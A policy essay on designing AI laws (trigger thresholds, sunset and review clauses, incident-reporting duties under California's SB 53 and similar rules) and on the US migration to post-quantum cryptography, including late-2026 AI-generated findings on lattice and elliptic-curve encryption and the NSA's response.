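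Some triggers are hard to measure. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration fell on both sides of 2, so a rule that took effect at 2 would have applied under some methods and not others, and a company could choose the method that suited it. The rule therefore has to name the method and the person who applies it. If new safeguards take a year to build, the trigger also has to come at least a year before the danger, and earlier if progress is speeding up. The NSA's benchmark under the June 2026 order is also a trigger, but it is secret, so outsiders cannot point out the mistake if it misses a dangerous model.

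### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is meant to make early action easy to correct, but the date may have nothing to do with whether the law is still useful. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected American companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks. It still had wide support in Congress, but Congress failed to renew it in time, and it lapsed for about six weeks from 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown. The balloon ban of 1899, by contrast, lapsed because some governments had come to want the weapon.

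An expiry date can also be too distant. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, and a later draft shortened the ban to five. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Five years is a very long time in AI, and Winter and Bullock doubt that Congress would have repealed the ban early or replaced it with a federal law.

A review clause is less likely to let a good law lapse by accident, since it only requires someone to look at the law again. SB 53 requires a California state department to advise the legislature each year, starting in 2027, on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The current definition depends on how much computing power a developer used in training. If smaller models become dangerous, they will stay outside the law unless the reviewers notice and the legislature acts.

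The European Union's AI Act requires regular reviews and lets officials amend its annexes and some procedures, but its basic definitions are fixed. For example, it applies to models rather than the companies that make them, and Winter and Bullock note that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

One policy is to let an agency define and update a law's terms. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model. An agency could have lowered the threshold far sooner than the legislature could have passed a new bill. But legislators had probably included the threshold to reassure small companies, and it would not reassure them if an agency could lower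 it at any time. The Supreme Court has also been limiting how much of this work Congress can hand to agencies.

### Duties to report

The Biden administration proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security about their safety tests and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. None of the companies objected to the basic idea, although some conservatives objected to its legal basis, the Defense Production Act, an emergency law from the Korean War. The rule depended on an executive order, and the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked that order.

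A California statute, SB 53, has required developers since January 2026 to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The company judges whether an incident qualifies, so if its staff think the incident was minor, or never notice it, the reporting period does not begin and the state does not learn of it. Whistleblowers and auditors are the natural check on these failures. Reporting a harmless incident usually wastes only an official's time, though too many trivial reports could cause officials to miss an important one.

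Winter and Bullock also doubt that states can keep detailed reports secure or make much use of them, and would prefer that companies send them to a federal agency. A foreign intelligence service would want a file of every leading developer's unfixed weaknesses, so an agency should be able to protect that file before it starts collecting the reports.

### Post-quantum cryptography

Governments have already had to make one large decision of this kind, about encryption. Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, but nobody is known to have built one, and nobody knows when someone will. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these problems with others that should be hard for quantum computers too.

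A government that waits for the quantum computer to replace its encryption will be too late, because spies are "already collecting encrypted information" to read once they can, as the NSA warned in a statement quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the timing as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the information has to stay secret, y the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out.

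Suppose x is 10 and the replacement takes from 2026 to 2035, so that y is 9. A message sent under the old system in 2035 has to stay secret until 2045, and a quantum computer built before then would expose it. A government that started the replacement only when the computer appeared would be 19 years late. This fits Kissinger's third premise almost exactly and requires no guess about an enemy's intentions.

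President Trump signed an order on post-quantum migration on 22 June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*. Federal agencies must protect the exchange of encryption keys in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and digital signatures by the end of 2031. The earlier deadline for keys makes sense because a spy can record an exchange today and break it in 2040, whereas an attacker can't forge signatures until the technology to do so exists. Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 to finish the whole migration.

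The order began with small steps. Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems* explains that each agency had 30 days to appoint someone to lead the work, then had to review its inventory and submit plans. An inventory is useful no matter when the threat arrives, because an agency cannot replace encryption it does not know it has. However, *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, a law firm's guide to the order, notes that agencies have some flexibility over which systems they designate as high-value assets. An agency short of money could exploit this by designating fewer.

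The US standards agency, NIST, asked researchers for post-quantum cryptographic methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. If it had waited for a quantum computer, or for AI to become good at mathematics, officials in 2026 would have had no replacement to recommend.

### The findings of November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published AI-generated results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. The most prominent was a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers found in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, against the present standards, the attack would need vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The attack matters because enlarging the lattices in a certain way to strengthen the standards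 would add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had thought.

The news therefore weakened confidence in the replacement methods, but not in the view that existing encryption needs replacing. The cryptographers still recommended continuing the switch, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far less effort. They also recommended hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics, and systems in which engineers can quickly replace one method with another. These let an agency act early and correct mistakes later. If someone breaks a lattice method in 2032, the other method in a well-designed hybrid still protects the agency while it installs a replacement. Dille and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption*, report that industry experts also concluded that organisations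 should switch faster.

Two days later, American security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affect some encryption now in use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their transition to post-quantum cryptography. Neither the agencies nor the companies said which methods were affected. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised at first, because he would have expected AI to find more weaknesses in the new methods, which researchers have studied for much less time than the old ones. From the NSA's list of methods to look for, he inferred that someone had weakened a common type of elliptic-curve encryption, and he later wrote that a reliable source had confirmed it. He thought the result almost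 certainly did not expose working systems.

On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST's statement named no vulnerable method. He fears the silence will lead to a panicked migration, which would be more expensive than a planned one and could take important systems offline. An organisation that began its inventory in June can move faster in December without much guesswork, but one that waited has to choose what to replace first when the government will not tell it which methods are weakest.

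Switching to post-quantum encryption is worthwhile in most futures. It protects secrets if a quantum computer arrives, and may also protect them if AI breaks the older methods on ordinary computers. If neither happens, organisations will have spent a lot of money and probably caused some failures, but they can keep the old methods alongside the new ones in the meantime. The switch is easier to defend than most AI policies because experts agree on the danger, tested replacements exist, and rivals have no reason to feel threatened when a country encrypts its own files better.

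The government's latest response may add to the uncertainty. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the AI companies' cryptography research and proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at the findings. Schneier expects a halt at OpenAI to help for only a few months, until openly available models catch up. Cryptographers would also rely on this research to find out whether the new standards are sound, and CIRG had asked the companies to do more of it and to publish what they tried.
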